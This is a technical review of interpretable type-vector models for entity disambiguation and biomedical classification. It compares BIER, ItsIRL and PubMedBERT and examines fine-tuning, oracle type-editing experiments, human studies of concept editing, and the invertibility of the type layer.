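In 2021, Garcia-Olano and colleagues tested their biomedical type vectors on disambiguation in clinical text. The vectors reached 84.0%, against 77.9% for the best trained baseline. Onoe and Durrett's general-domain type vectors reached 69.8%, so named dimensions are not enough if the names and the training text come from the wrong field. The 14-point difference between the two sets of type vectors can't be attributed to the medical types alone, because the biomedical model also used a different BERT variant and different training data.

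On the Cancer Genetics data, the source of the "thyroid carcinomas" example, the type vectors reached 87.5% when the system could copy a class from any of the 10,935 training mentions. PubMedBERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on biomedical papers, reached 96.1% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the type model raised its score to 96.0% but broke the link between its dimensions and their names. With this much labelled data, the type vectors without fine-tuning made about three times as many errors as either fine-tuned model.

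The order reversed below about 100 labelled examples per class, where the type vectors did better than fine-tuned PubMedBERT. A similarity measure can use even a single labelled example, while fine-tuning must learn which features of the text matter from the same few examples. This is probably the most practical argument for frozen type vectors, since a hospital or laboratory with a new set of categories may only be able to label a few dozen mentions of each. But PubMedBERT had no type training, so the advantage may not depend on the type names.

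Garcia-Olano and colleagues also trained a classifier on top of each frozen model. It reached 68.0% with type vectors and 36.2% with PubMedBERT. This gap may overstate the difference in the quality of the vectors, because the PubMedBERT classifier had most likely learned little beyond which class was the most common. Of the 6,955 test mentions, 2,520 belong to the class "Gene or gene product", so always giving that answer would also score 36.2%.

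The 68.0% is also oddly low. As Garcia-Olano and colleagues explained in 2022, it came from a single linear layer trained on the type vectors. Copying the class of the most similar mention scored almost 20 points higher with the same vectors and labels, so the type vectors contain useful information that the linear layer missed. The layer had more than a million weights (68,304 types times 16 classes), and nearly all its inputs were close to zero, which may have slowed its training. Whatever the cause, comparing 68.0% with 36.2% mostly means comparing two poorly trained classifiers.

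A test of sentence similarity shows a different weakness. In the BIOSSES data, experts rated pairs of sentences from biomedical papers from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (equivalent). The frozen type model had a mean squared error of 5.05, compared with 1.14 for fine-tuned PubMedBERT. Guessing 2 for every pair would give an error of at most 4, so the model did worse than a constant guess. The test set has only 20 pairs, but an error this large suggests that the outputs were on the wrong scale. A trained decoder on the same type layer later reduced the error to 1.59, so the type vectors did contain some useful information.

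### Is it the names or the training?

Unlike plain BERT, the type model has named dimensions and extra training on typed mentions. The training data ranges from about 5,500 examples for the coreference model to a dataset of 37 million for the biomedical one. Comparing the type model with plain BERT can't separate the effects of these two differences. A better comparison is between the type vector t and the dense vector h from which the same model computes it.

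Onoe and Durrett compared three representations on coreference, using cosine similarity for each. Plain BERT-large scored 52.7%, barely better than guessing. The type model, which started as BERT-large, scored 69.0% with its dense vector and 80.1% with its type vector. By this comparison, about 16 points of the 27-point gain came from typing supervision and 11 from switching to named dimensions.

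But the model computes t from h alone, so those 11 points can't come from additional information about the mention. The type layer can, however, arrange the information in h to suit cosine similarity. Plain BERT shows how much this matters. BERT-base scored 54.4% with cosine similarity and 80.6% with a trained classifier. The classifier also learned how to combine BERT's layers, but it could only use information already in the frozen network.

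There is also a mathematical reason to distrust the 69.0%. Training on types determines the scores E h, but it doesn't fully determine the scale of each number in h. If D is a diagonal matrix that stretches or shrinks these numbers, then

E h = (E D⁻¹)(D h)

so a model with the rescaled matrix and vectors gives every mention the same types. Suppose that two mentions have the dense vectors (2, −1) and (2, 1), with a cosine similarity of 3/5, or 0.6. Now multiply the second number in each vector by 3 and divide the second column of E by 3. The type scores stay the same, but the dense vectors are now (2, −3) and (2, 3), and their similarity is −5/13, or about −0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer based on the dense vectors changes from "same entity" to "different entities", while the answer based on type vectors can't change.

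Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) that this freedom can make cosine similarities arbitrary in some linear models. In others, the similarities depend on the penalties used to keep the parameters small. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but blames the mismatch between training with dot products and comparing by angle. Bouhsine proposes fixing the length of the vectors during training, since normalising them afterwards doesn't remove the distortion. The dense vectors in the type model have this mismatch, because training used only their dot products with the rows of E.

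Plain BERT's 52.7% and 54.4% may be too low for another reason. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that between one and five dimensions dominate cosine similarity in BERT and similar models. When they removed one dimension from the last-layer vectors of a base-sized BERT, the new similarities explained only about 21% of the variation in the original ones. These dimensions had no comparable influence on the model's word predictions. Standardising every dimension, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, brought the similarities closer to human judgements. Onoe and Durrett don't report trying this, and they don't mention a separate threshold for dense vectors, although 0.5 may suit type vectors much better than dense ones.

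On Cancer Genetics, unlike on coreference, the type vectors did slightly worse than dense vectors from the same model. When Garcia-Olano and colleagues classified each mention by its most similar labelled example, the type vectors scored 87.5% and the dense vectors 88.2%. These two scores are swapped between two tables in their 2021 paper, so this report follows their 2022 paper, which gives 87.5% for the type vectors. The difference is about 49 of 6,955 mentions, so on this task the named dimensions made the vectors readable with almost no loss of accuracy.

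One likely reason for the contrast with coreference is that finding the most similar example requires only a ranking. If all the dense similarities are too high, the ranking stays the same, but a fixed threshold gives wrong answers. Training a classifier on the coreference model's dense vectors would help test this explanation. If it reached about 80%, the 11-point gap would be due to cosine similarity and the threshold, and typing supervision would account for most of the improvement.

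Naming the dimensions has a clearer function in disambiguation, where mentions and descriptions have separately trained encoders. The 500th number in one encoder's dense vector has no particular relation to the 500th number in the other's, so only the shared type inventory makes their outputs comparable. Training both encoders together can also make dense vectors comparable, by placing a mention close to the description of the right entity. VERBALIZED, which Polat and colleagues used as their main baseline, is trained this way and scores 88.2 on AIDA without named dimensions.

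## How can a model be fine-tuned while the types keep their meaning?

BIER, a biomedical type model from 2021, had to stay frozen so that each dimension would still match its named type, and with plenty of labelled data it did much worse than a fine-tuned PubMedBERT. ItsIRL, from 2022, also keeps the type layer frozen but adds a trainable network after it. On the Cancer Genetics data, ItsIRL made about a third fewer errors than BIER but still about twice as many as PubMedBERT. The researchers didn't report the comparison needed to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from keeping the types readable.

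### What training on a task does to a type

While the model learns types, every step compares a type's value with its correct label. When engineers then train the same network end to end on a task, they usually have labels only for the task. For a type j with score sⱼ and value tⱼ = σ(sⱼ), the slopes of the two losses with respect to the score are:

typing: tⱼ − t*ⱼ

task: (∂L_task / ∂tⱼ) · tⱼ(1 − tⱼ)

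The correct label t*ⱼ appears only in the first line. The second line depends only on whether a higher value would help with the task.

In the earlier worked example, "organ" had a value of 0.50 for "thyroid carcinomas", and a training step lowered it to 0.44 because the correct label was 0. Suppose a new classifier must decide whether the mention belongs to the class Cancer. It multiplies each type's value by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a sigmoid. The new weights start out random, so "organ" might have a weight of 2. If the classifier currently gives Cancer a probability of 0.5, the slope for "organ" is (0.5 − 1) × 2 × 0.25 = −0.25. A step of the same size as before changes the row for "organ" from (0.5, 1) to (0.55, 0.975), which raises its value from 0.50 to 0.53. This step makes the model slightly worse at recognising organs while slightly improving its classification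 of Cancer.

Freezing the matrix E wouldn't stop the types from losing their meaning, because BERT's parameters also change and every type score depends on BERT's output h. A small change in h can alter thousands of types that have nothing to do with the task. Most of the damage probably happens this way, because the factor tⱼ(1 − tⱼ) is tiny for a type with a value near zero, so the task loss barely changes that type's row in E.

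Garcia-Olano and colleagues measured the effect on BIOSSES, the sentence-similarity test, by counting how many of the 68,304 types scored above a threshold on average:

| Threshold | Type layer frozen | After end-to-end fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33.6 | 5,723 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 780 |
| 0.25 | 4.4 | 330 |

The training set had only 64 sentence pairs. Hardly any pair of sentences is about 780 different kinds of thing, and nobody could read through a list that long for every prediction. However, a count can't show whether any particular value fits its name.

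### A decoder after the type layer

ItsIRL computes the dense vector h and the type vector t in the same way as BIER. It then projects t down to a smaller vector and passes it through a decoder, a network with three layers, whose output ĥ has as many numbers as h:

h = BERT(mention, sentence),  t = σ(E h),  ĥ = decoder(t)

Before task training, the decoder learns to make ĥ match h. The reconstruction loss, L_recon, is the average squared difference between the entries of the two vectors. If h is (2, −1) and the decoder returns (1.7, −0.8), the loss is (0.09 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.065. Training on millions of mentions teaches the decoder how types combine, so it doesn't have to learn this from a task's few thousand labelled examples.

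Garcia-Olano and colleagues describe two ways to train the model. The first trains all the parts together with a combined loss,

L = L_recon + λ L_et,

where L_et is the typing loss and λ sets its weight. The typing loss is essential here. Without it, the network could make reconstruction trivial by giving every mention the same h. Even with it, a low λ might let the model use type values to store whatever helps rebuild h. A similar problem occurs in concept bottleneck models, where *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found that a low weight on the concept loss improves task performance but gives poorly learned concepts that carry extra information about the answer.

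The second way is to freeze a finished type model and train only the decoder, using L_recon alone. Garcia-Olano and colleagues did this with the published BIER model, so ItsIRL's type layer is identical to BIER's. The published results therefore don't show how well the combined loss works or which λ is best.

For a new task, the researchers add a linear layer after the decoder and train both on the task's labels. The encoder and type layer stay frozen, so a given text has the same type vector before and after fine-tuning. This also makes it meaningful for a person to edit the type values of a fine-tuned model.

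In work on concept bottleneck models, this is called sequential training. The second half of the model learns from predicted concepts, including the wrong ones, rather than from correct annotations (*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, 2025). This suits a noisy type inventory because the decoder can learn to give unhelpful types, such as "rtt", less influence. Freezing preserves bad values along with good ones, so "rtt" itself stays as noisy as it was in BIER.

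The decoder does make it harder to see how each type affects the answer. With BIER's dot product, a person could see how much each type contributed to a match. In ItsIRL, the types are still readable, but three ordinary neural network layers lie between them and the answer.

### Results on two biomedical tasks

In the table, higher is better for accuracy and lower is better for squared error.

| Model | Types keep their names | Cancer Genetics accuracy | BIOSSES squared error |
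|---|---|---|---|
| BIER, frozen | yes | 87.5% | 5.05 |
| ItsIRL, encoder frozen | yes | 91.9% | 1.59 |
| ItsIRL, trained end to end | no | 95.7% | 1.15 |
| PubMedBERT, fine-tuned | has no types | 96.1% | 1.14 |

On Cancer Genetics, ItsIRL classifies about 300 more mentions correctly than BIER, far too many to be due to chance. The exact figure is less certain, because the paper reports a different accuracy for ItsIRL in its experiment on editing types: 91.48%, or 592 errors. The two results differ by about 29 mentions, which may come from separate training runs.

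Part of the gain came from pre-training the decoder, which raised accuracy by three points from the 88.9% reached with random initial parameters. Replacing the decoder with a single linear layer gave only 68.1%, but this is the oddly low result from 2021, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of a deeper decoder. Decoders with five and eight layers did about as well as the one with three, so a bigger decoder is unlikely to close the gap with PubMedBERT.

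ItsIRL's accuracy also varied between classes, with an F1 of 96.3 for "Gene or gene product" but only 81.7 for "Multi-tissue structure" and 74.9 for "Tissue". Garcia-Olano and colleagues point out that some of the types most associated with these two classes, such as "soft tissue" and "nephron", were relatively rare in pre-training, so the model may have learned them less well. But the two classes are also much rarer than genes, and judging by their names, even a person could easily confuse them.

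ItsIRL's improvement over BIER on BIOSSES, from 5.05 to 1.59, is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it could come from learning the right scale. If the experts' ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 4, guessing 2 for every pair would give an expected error of 16/12, or about 1.33. The real ratings may be spread differently, but ItsIRL may have done no better than a constant guess, and even PubMedBERT's 1.14 isn't far below 1.33.

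The task also fits the type layer badly. The type layer was trained on a mention followed by its sentence, but the researchers gave the model the two sentences with a separator between them. A list of types can describe what the sentences are about, but it has no obvious way to represent how closely they agree.

### The price of readable types

On Cancer Genetics, ItsIRL closes 4.4 points of the 8.6-point gap between BIER and PubMedBERT, or about half. It still gets 8.1% of the mentions wrong, compared with 3.9% for PubMedBERT. Choosing ItsIRL over PubMedBERT for its readable types therefore means accepting roughly 290 more errors in 6,955 mentions.

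It would be a mistake to conclude that the type layer itself loses this much information. PubMedBERT differs from ItsIRL in having no type layer, but also in having an encoder that learned from the task. Separating the two effects takes four results, and Garcia-Olano and colleagues report three:

| | Encoder frozen | Encoder trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Answer computed from the type vector | 91.9% | 95.7% |
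| Answer computed from the dense vector | not reported | 96.1% |

Going through the type layer lowers the score by only 0.4 points when the encoder can adapt. If the answer has to go through the type layer, freezing the encoder lowers the score by 3.8 points, so most of the loss comes with freezing. But the two losses needn't add up, because only a trained encoder can reshape the type vector to suit the task.

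No result is reported for a decoder of the same size trained on the frozen type model's dense vector h. If it scored about 92%, naming the dimensions would barely lower the score, and almost all of the loss would come from freezing the encoder. A score of about 95% would mean that the relevant information is much harder for the decoder to extract from t than from h. The earlier comparison by most similar example, in which h scored 88.2% and t 87.5%, suggests a small difference. However, that method uses the vectors as they are, and a trained decoder might extract much more from one than from the other.

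ItsIRL's decoder learned to rebuild h from t, but a decoder that takes h as input would learn nothing from rebuilding h. The simplest way to make this experiment fair is to start both decoders from random parameters, in which case 88.9% is the figure to compare with. Garcia-Olano and colleagues have released their code and trained models, so the experiment would be a small project.

*Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025), a later study of a similar design, did include such a comparison. It doesn't cite ItsIRL, but it also puts named dimensions in the middle of a language model and trains the part after them to reproduce the original model's vectors. The study used a small sentence encoder with six layers and 384 numbers per vector, with 100 Wikipedia categories as concepts. A concept's value depends on how similar the text's vector is to the vector for the concept's name, so the method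 needs no labelled examples. The part of the network before the concepts stays frozen, since changing it would make the stored concept vectors out of date.

Bidusa and Markovitch then trained the same kind of classifier on the original encoder and on the version with concepts. With one general-purpose concept layer, accuracy went from 91.63% to 91.78% on news topics, from 90.78% to 90.44% on restaurant and business reviews, and from 98.25% to 98.39% on Wikipedia articles. Evidently, named dimensions don't have to reduce accuracy much. But these tasks have 2 to 14 broad classes, and 100 unrestricted numbers can carry a lot of information whatever they are called. The concepts for the reviews included "Potato museums", which is unlikely to explain the classifier's accuracy. A layer with 100 random directions would have been a useful control.

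### Letting the encoder learn

Since freezing the encoder accounts for most of the loss, the obvious next step is to let it change a little without changing what the types mean. Several methods from 2026 do something like this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a dense vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers usually name the features after training, by looking at what activates them.

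Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, measured how much ordinary fine-tuning disturbs such features in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When they fine-tuned it to classify photographs, only 19% of the original features survived. They then added a penalty for activating any feature that had been inactive for the same image in the original model, and another for changes that the features couldn't represent. With these penalties, 78% survived, and accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 81.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Penalising the squared change in the dense vector instead gave almost the same accuracy, 82.8%, but preserved 67% of the features.

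A penalty on newly active features would discourage the jump from 8 active types to 780, but it still allows already active features to become stronger or weaker. In one example, the fine-tuned model correctly identified a pirate ship because its "pirate ship" feature had become stronger than its "schooner" feature. Such changes are harmless if a feature's strength only expresses its importance, but a type value is supposed to be a probability. If training lowers "disease" from 0.9 to 0.3 because the task doesn't need that type, the new value is wrong.

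A stricter penalty keeps the values themselves in place. Kowsar, Medri and colleagues (2026), in *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest*, penalise the squared change in 128 chosen features during training, measured against a frozen copy of the model. A second penalty discourages weight changes outside the directions most relevant to the task. They tested this with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions lowered its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 61.5% to 27.6% without the penalties and to 43.5% with them.

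Restricting the weights alone was less reliable. After CLIP learned to classify aircraft, its accuracy on a set of everyday images was 53.1% with plain LoRA, 72.0% with both penalties, and 43.8% when the researchers strictly confined the weight changes to task directions. Kowsar and colleagues explain that the directions for different features overlap, so a change made for the task can still alter features that were supposed to stay the same. Anyone adapting the method to a type layer should therefore check the type values as well as limit the weight changes.

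For a type layer, the corresponding loss would be

L = L_task + μ Σⱼ (tⱼ − tⱼ⁰)²,

where tⱼ⁰ is the value from the frozen copy and μ sets the strength of the penalty. But there is a catch that doesn't arise with CLIP or Llama. Those models compute their answers from the whole dense vector, so they can learn a task while the chosen features stay fixed. ItsIRL's decoder receives only the type vector. If the penalty worked perfectly, the decoder would get exactly the same input as with a frozen encoder, and accuracy couldn't improve at all.

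Any gain from training ItsIRL's encoder must therefore come from changing the type values. Some changes would correct errors. For example, BIER gave "medullary thyroid carcinoma" too low a value on "thyroid cancer", and raising it would improve the type vector and could help the classification. Other changes would make the types encode the task's classes instead of their original meanings. The task loss rewards both kinds of change equally. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a possible example of the second kind. A bird classifier with 16 concepts, trained jointly with the task, reached 65.84%, while a matched model whose concepts also had to work as part of larger sets reached 63.24%. The paper attributes the difference to the first model's greater freedom to distort its concepts.

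Telling corrections from distortions requires labels for the types. *Tree of Concepts* (2026) gets them for clinical data from a decision tree, which defines the concepts and assigns one to each patient record. The model can then keep training on both the concept loss and the task loss as the data change. Biomedical text has no such tree, but engineers could mix some of BIER's 37 million typed examples into the task training. The typing loss would then allow corrections that agree with the labels and discourage other changes. However, the labels are noisy, and giving this loss a low weight would risk leakage again.

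Another option is to train the encoder on the task before adding the named layer. *Gated Concept Adapters* tried a version of this for classifying emotions in text. Its end-to-end concept model did worse than an ordinary RoBERTa classifier, but starting from an encoder already trained on the task and then freezing it removed much of the difference. Those concepts are named only after training, so training could not change what the names meant. With a type layer, engineers would fine-tune PubMedBERT on the task, freeze it, and then train E on the typed examples. They would have to retrain E for every task, and it might not work well for types the task doesn't need. If fine-tuning disturbs PubMedBERT's features as much as it did CLIP's, the encoder may no longer represent the information those types depend on.

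## Can people fix a model's errors by editing the types?

In experiments from 2020 to 2022, editing types turned many wrong answers into right ones. But the researchers always used the correct answers, either to write the edits or to decide where to apply them. Nobody has measured what happens when a person who doesn't know the answer reads a type vector and corrects it. The closest evidence comes from 2026 studies of other text models, which found small gains.

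### Eleven rules for news stories

On CoNLL-YAGO, a disambiguation test made from news stories, Onoe and Durrett's model confused Spain's women's and men's tennis teams. They fixed this with a rule that applies when "Fed Cup", the women's team competition, appears in the context. The rule sets the types "women's", "tennis", "teams" and "sports" to 1, and sets "davis cup" and "davis cup teams", which belong to the men's competition, to 0.

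Suppose the mention "Spain" has values 0.2 on "women's" and 0.7 on "davis cup", while the page for the women's team has (1, 0) and the page for the men's team has (0, 1). The cosine similarities are 0.27 and 0.96, so the program picks the men's team. After the rule changes the mention's values to (1, 0), the similarities are 1 and 0, and the program picks the women's team without retraining.

Onoe and Durrett wrote 11 rules based on errors they had observed. The rules raised accuracy on the validation data from 85.3% to 87.0%, a gain of about 80 mentions out of 4,800. They apply to every matching mention, including those the model already had right, so the gain is net of any correct answers they spoiled. Onoe and Durrett give no result for the test data.

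The gain there would probably be smaller, because seven of the 11 rules apply only to one particular name. When the mention is "Jansher" and the context contains "squash", one rule sets "1969 births" to 1 and "1963 births" to 0, presumably to separate Jansher Khan from his rival Jahangir Khan. When the mention is "Jordan" and the context contains "Venice festival", another rule raises types including "1950 births", "20th-century Irish novelists" and "BAFTA winners (people)". These types describe the film director Neil Jordan and hardly anyone else, so the rule comes close to specifying the answer directly. The other four rules depend only on the subject of the story and are more likely to carry over. One of them raises "football" whenever the context contains "soccer", which should help when "China" means the national team.

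Onoe and Durrett point out that the edited vectors can also be used for other tasks, such as coreference. This is an advantage if the edit is true of the mention, as when a rule for "Wall Street" replaces the type "streets" with "stock" and "exchanges". But the cricket rule, as printed, gives every mention in a cricket story the type "England in international cricket", even if the mention refers to a Pakistani bowler. Such an edit can help pick the right page while making the description of the mention less accurate.

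### When the dense vector is right and the types are wrong

In 2021, Garcia-Olano and colleagues used the types to look for the causes of errors. They had BIER answer each test question twice, once using its dense vector and once using its type vector, and collected the mentions for which only the dense vector gave the right answer. In these cases, the dense vector contained useful information that was missing from the types.

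Some of the types were plainly wrong. "Anthony Campbell" scored high on "flora of Asia", and "Guy Davis" on "hemoglobins" and "Texas". Garcia-Olano and colleagues concluded that the model has a general problem with people's names. But only four of the 38 mentions they list are people's names, and many of the other errors seem to come from similar spellings. The top types for "psychological dependence" include "crown dependencies", and those for "dissociation constant" include "wine regions of South Africa", perhaps because of the wine district of Constantia. The biomedical pipeline sometimes searched Wikipedia for the words of a mention, so these types may have come from the training labels.

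A person could easily correct the wine regions. But the answer for "methylation" was wrong even though its top types included "epigenetics" and "methylation", so a reader couldn't tell from that list what to change.

People can also compare types across many mentions. Garcia-Olano and colleagues ranked types by how often they appeared among a mention's 20 most probable types, with separate rankings for wrong and right answers. "Circulatory system" ranked 46th for wrong answers and 293rd for right ones, and "kidney" ranked 61st and 284th. This suggested that the model had trouble with anatomy, where ItsIRL also did badly a year later.

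The researchers suggested rules, extra training examples or lower weights for the types that often go wrong, but didn't test any of these. They calculated what the accuracy would be if the program used the dense vector's answer whenever only that answer was right. This oracle result depends on knowing the correct answers, which are unavailable when the model is in use. On clinical disambiguation, accuracy would rise from 84.0% to 91.7%, or by about 61 of 800 mentions. On Cancer Genetics, it would rise from 88.2%, the dense vector's score, to 91.9%.

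On Cancer Genetics, these figures imply that only the dense vector was right for 4.4% of mentions and only the type vector for 3.7%. The split is nearly even, so a program needs some way to tell which answer to trust. Garcia-Olano and colleagues suggest using the model's confidence, but they didn't try it. Switching to the dense vector would also remove the readable explanation for those answers.

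### Raising and lowering types in ItsIRL

In the most direct test, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2022) edited the types of the 592 Cancer Genetics test mentions that ItsIRL had misclassified. To approximate what a non-expert might choose, they built a set of types for each class by searching the type names for a few strings. The Cell set has 357 types with "cell" in their names, and the Cancer set has 155 with "cancer" or "neoplasm".

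They then tried lowering the types in the set for the wrongly predicted class, raising those in the set for the true class, and doing both. After each edit, the decoder computed a new answer. The last row of the table uses whichever edit worked best for each combination of true and predicted class.

| Edit | Errors fixed, of 592 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91.48% |
| Lower types of the wrong class | 169 | 93.91% |
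| Raise types of the true class | 296 | 95.74% |
| Both | 292 | 95.68% |
| Best edit for each pattern | 361 | 96.68% |

The results vary widely from one pattern to another:

| True class | Predicted class | Errors | Fixed by lowering | Fixed by raising | Fixed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | Gene | 34 | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| Simple chemical | Gene | 65 | 59 | 48 | 64 |
| Gene | Organism | 15 | 15 | 0 | 6 |
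| Cancer | Cell | 16 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Organism | Cell | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pathological formation | Cancer | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the type sets with each class's usual types explains much of this variation. Garcia-Olano and colleagues built a profile of each class by adding up the type vectors of its correctly classified training mentions and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1. For Cell, "cell (biology)" has the value 1, and the next-highest type has only 0.35. The search for "cell" finds this top type, so raising the set works every time.

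The search string for Pathological formation was "pathological", which occurs in only three type names. The search missed the strongest types in the class's profile: "disease", "wound", "medical emergencies" and "injury". Lowering the Cancer set didn't help either, probably because it left "disease", "oncology" and "malignancy" unchanged, and all three are strong in the Cancer profile.

The Organism set has a similar problem. It contains types with "organ" in their names, which would include "organic reactions", but none of the ten strongest types for organisms, such as "humans" and "mammals described in 1758". Raising the Cancer set fixed 14 of the 16 errors in which the model mistook a cancer for a cell, but lowering the Cell set as well undid all 14 corrections. Cancers often have types with "cell" in their names, such as "squamous-cell carcinoma" and "cell growth", so lowering the Cell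 set removed evidence for cancer.

It is less clear why raising the Gene set fixed none of the genes that the model mistook for organisms. The set may include types that describe plants, such as "asteraceae genera", because the search excluded "general" and "generation" but apparently not "genera".

Better sets of types would probably fix more errors, as Garcia-Olano and colleagues expect. But choosing them requires knowing which types the decoder relies on, and people can't tell this from the names alone. Someone correcting the model's error on a wound would reasonably raise "wound", but would have no reason to raise "tongue", which is also among the ten strongest types for Pathological formation.

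### Does the edited model beat PubMedBERT?

Garcia-Olano and colleagues report that with the best edit for each pattern, ItsIRL reaches 96.78% and overtakes PubMedBERT, which scored 96.1%. Their own counts give a slightly lower figure:

(6,955 − 592 + 361) / 6,955 = 6,724 / 6,955 ≈ 96.68%

The printed figure is probably a typing error, and the corrected one is still higher than PubMedBERT's. (Their table also says that lowering types fixed 46.8%, but this is its share of the 361 fixable errors. It fixed 28.5% of all 592.)

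The bigger problem is that the editing procedure used the correct answers, while PubMedBERT used only the text. The procedure edited only the mentions that ItsIRL had got wrong, and raising types required the true class, which is enough on its own to score 100%. The procedure also used the test results to choose the best edit for each pattern. Without that choice, the highest score is 95.74%, below PubMedBERT's.

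The 96.68% accuracy is an oracle result and can't be expected in use because, as Garcia-Olano and colleagues acknowledge, their method requires knowing whether and how a prediction is wrong. They aimed to show that editing types affects the answer in an intuitive way, and the experiment supports this for many patterns. In ItsIRL, all information about the text passes through the type layer, so large enough edits were bound to change some answers. More interestingly, editing types with suitable names often changed answers in the right direction.

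Lowering types comes closest to something a reviewer could do, because the reviewer only needs to know that an answer is wrong to lower the types for the class the model predicted. This edit fixed 169 errors, but the researchers applied it only to wrong answers and left the 6,363 correct ones alone. If they had applied it to every mention, the model would have become less accurate overall if the edit had made more than 169 correct answers (2.7%) wrong. This could easily happen, since lowering the predicted class's types removes evidence for the right class when the answer is correct.

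Applying the same edits to correct answers would also help show whether raising types corrects the model or overrides it. In the error patterns that Garcia-Olano and colleagues list, raising the Cell set fixed all 109 misclassified cells, whatever the model had taken them for. The edit may have brought out evidence that was already in the vector. But it set 357 types to high values, when a typical vector has about eight above 0.1, and that might make the decoder answer Cell for any mention. If so, raising the same set for correctly classified genes would change those answers to Cell too.

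Another missing control is editing random sets of types of the same size. Any large disturbance changes some answers, and some wrong ones may become right by luck. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a careful version of this control for images, shuffling which concepts the edits apply to while keeping the number of concepts per image and their overall frequencies the same. The benefit of the edits depended on the match between names and dimensions. Matching frequencies would matter for ItsIRL too, because the decoder has probably learned to ignore many rare types.

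Finally, the experiment needs experts who see the sentence and the types but not the answer. Cancer Genetics is a poor task for this because its classes are similar to the types. Anyone who can tell that "cell" should be high has already classified the mention as a Cell and could enter it directly. Editing is more useful when the named properties are easier to judge than the answer, as with the bone spurs in Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays.

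*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) also uses oracle edits. Its system writes a caption for an image, then classifies the caption. Adding a concept from the true class to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the 20 classes with the most errors. As in ItsIRL, whoever adds the concept has to know the true class first.

### Corrections in other text models

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include some of the missing controls in *REC-CBM*, a paper on automated grading. Their model scores a student's written answer on seven or eight concepts, such as "thesis clarity" and "use of evidence", and computes a grade from these scores. To simulate a teacher's edits, they replaced the concept scores with correct, deliberately wrong or random ones. They report accuracy over all answers, so the results reflect any correct grades that the edits made wrong.

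The concept scores clearly affect the grade, but careless edits can lower accuracy far more than perfect edits raise it. On short computer-science answers, correct scores raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, random scores lowered it to 37.5%, and wrong scores lowered it to 27.5%. On two other datasets, correct scores added three to six points, while random scores lowered accuracy by roughly 34 and 44 points. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because one of these experiments starts from 72%, although the best result for that dataset elsewhere in the paper is 64.2%.

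The small gains also limit what a real teacher could achieve. With all eight concepts corrected, the model still gave about 30% of the essays the wrong grade, so most of its errors remained. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of this to a step that deliberately weakens extreme concept scores, including corrected ones, before computing the grade.

Basu and colleagues found that editing concepts related to medical hazards in Steerling-8B, a large language model with named concepts, worked no better than editing random concepts.

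Experiments with real people are rare. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest, in which 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. Each participant saw ten emails, eight of which the model had classified correctly. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer, some also saw six concepts such as "time pressure", and some could change the concepts and watch the answer update.

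Participants working alone were right 76% of the time. Accuracy was 81% for those who saw the model's answer, 83% for those who also saw its concepts, and 83% for those who could also edit the concepts. These three aided groups did not differ significantly. But on the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw concepts they couldn't edit were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. Reading the concepts apparently helped them notice some of the model's errors.

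Bogani and colleagues also ran a study with photographs of birds. From the two studies, they conclude that concepts and editing help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people actively use the controls. The last condition is less certain because participants who chose to edit may have been more careful in general. People may also edit to learn how the model behaves. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that participants made fewer edits as the study went on, and interprets this as a sign of such learning.

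Editing a type layer would be harder than editing in the email study, where participants had only six concepts to check. Spotting a false type among the eight or so with noticeable values is manageable, but adding a missing one means finding it among 68,304 names. Missing types may also be the more important problem, since raising types fixed 296 of ItsIRL's errors and lowering them fixed only 169. People could instead describe the correction in ordinary words, as *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets them do for images. A language model could then look for the matching types, which should work better than searching the names directly, where "organ" can bring up "organic reactions".

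## Does the type layer limit what the rest of the model can read?

ItsIRL's decoder receives only the type vector, but its answer may depend on more than the few types a person would read. Hardly any of the 68,304 types have a noticeable value, yet the type vector in principle contains everything that was in the dense vector, and much of that information may lie in values too small for anyone to look at.

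### Getting the dense vector back

The papers on type vectors don't work out whether the step from the dense vector h to the type vector t = σ(E h) is reversible, but the algebra is short. Undoing the sigmoid gives the score of each type:

sⱼ = log(tⱼ / (1 − tⱼ))

These scores satisfy s = E h, which is a set of linear equations with one equation per type and one unknown per number in h. ItsIRL has 68,304 equations and only 768 unknowns. If the columns of E are linearly independent (in other words, if E has full column rank), there is exactly one solution, and the pseudo-inverse of E gives it:

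h = (EᵀE)⁻¹ Eᵀ s

In the earlier four-type example, "thyroid carcinomas" had a score of 4 on "disease" and 0 on "organ". The rows for these types were (1.5, −1) and (0.5, 1), so

1.5h₁ − h₂ = 4

0.5h₁ + h₂ = 0

Adding the two equations gives 2h₁ = 4, so h is (2, −1), the vector the example started from.

The scores for "organ" and "protein", 0 and −3, also give the same h, although a carcinoma is neither. Likewise, any 768 types with linearly independent rows determine h in ItsIRL. One could delete almost 99% of the types, including all those that apply to the mention, and still recover h.

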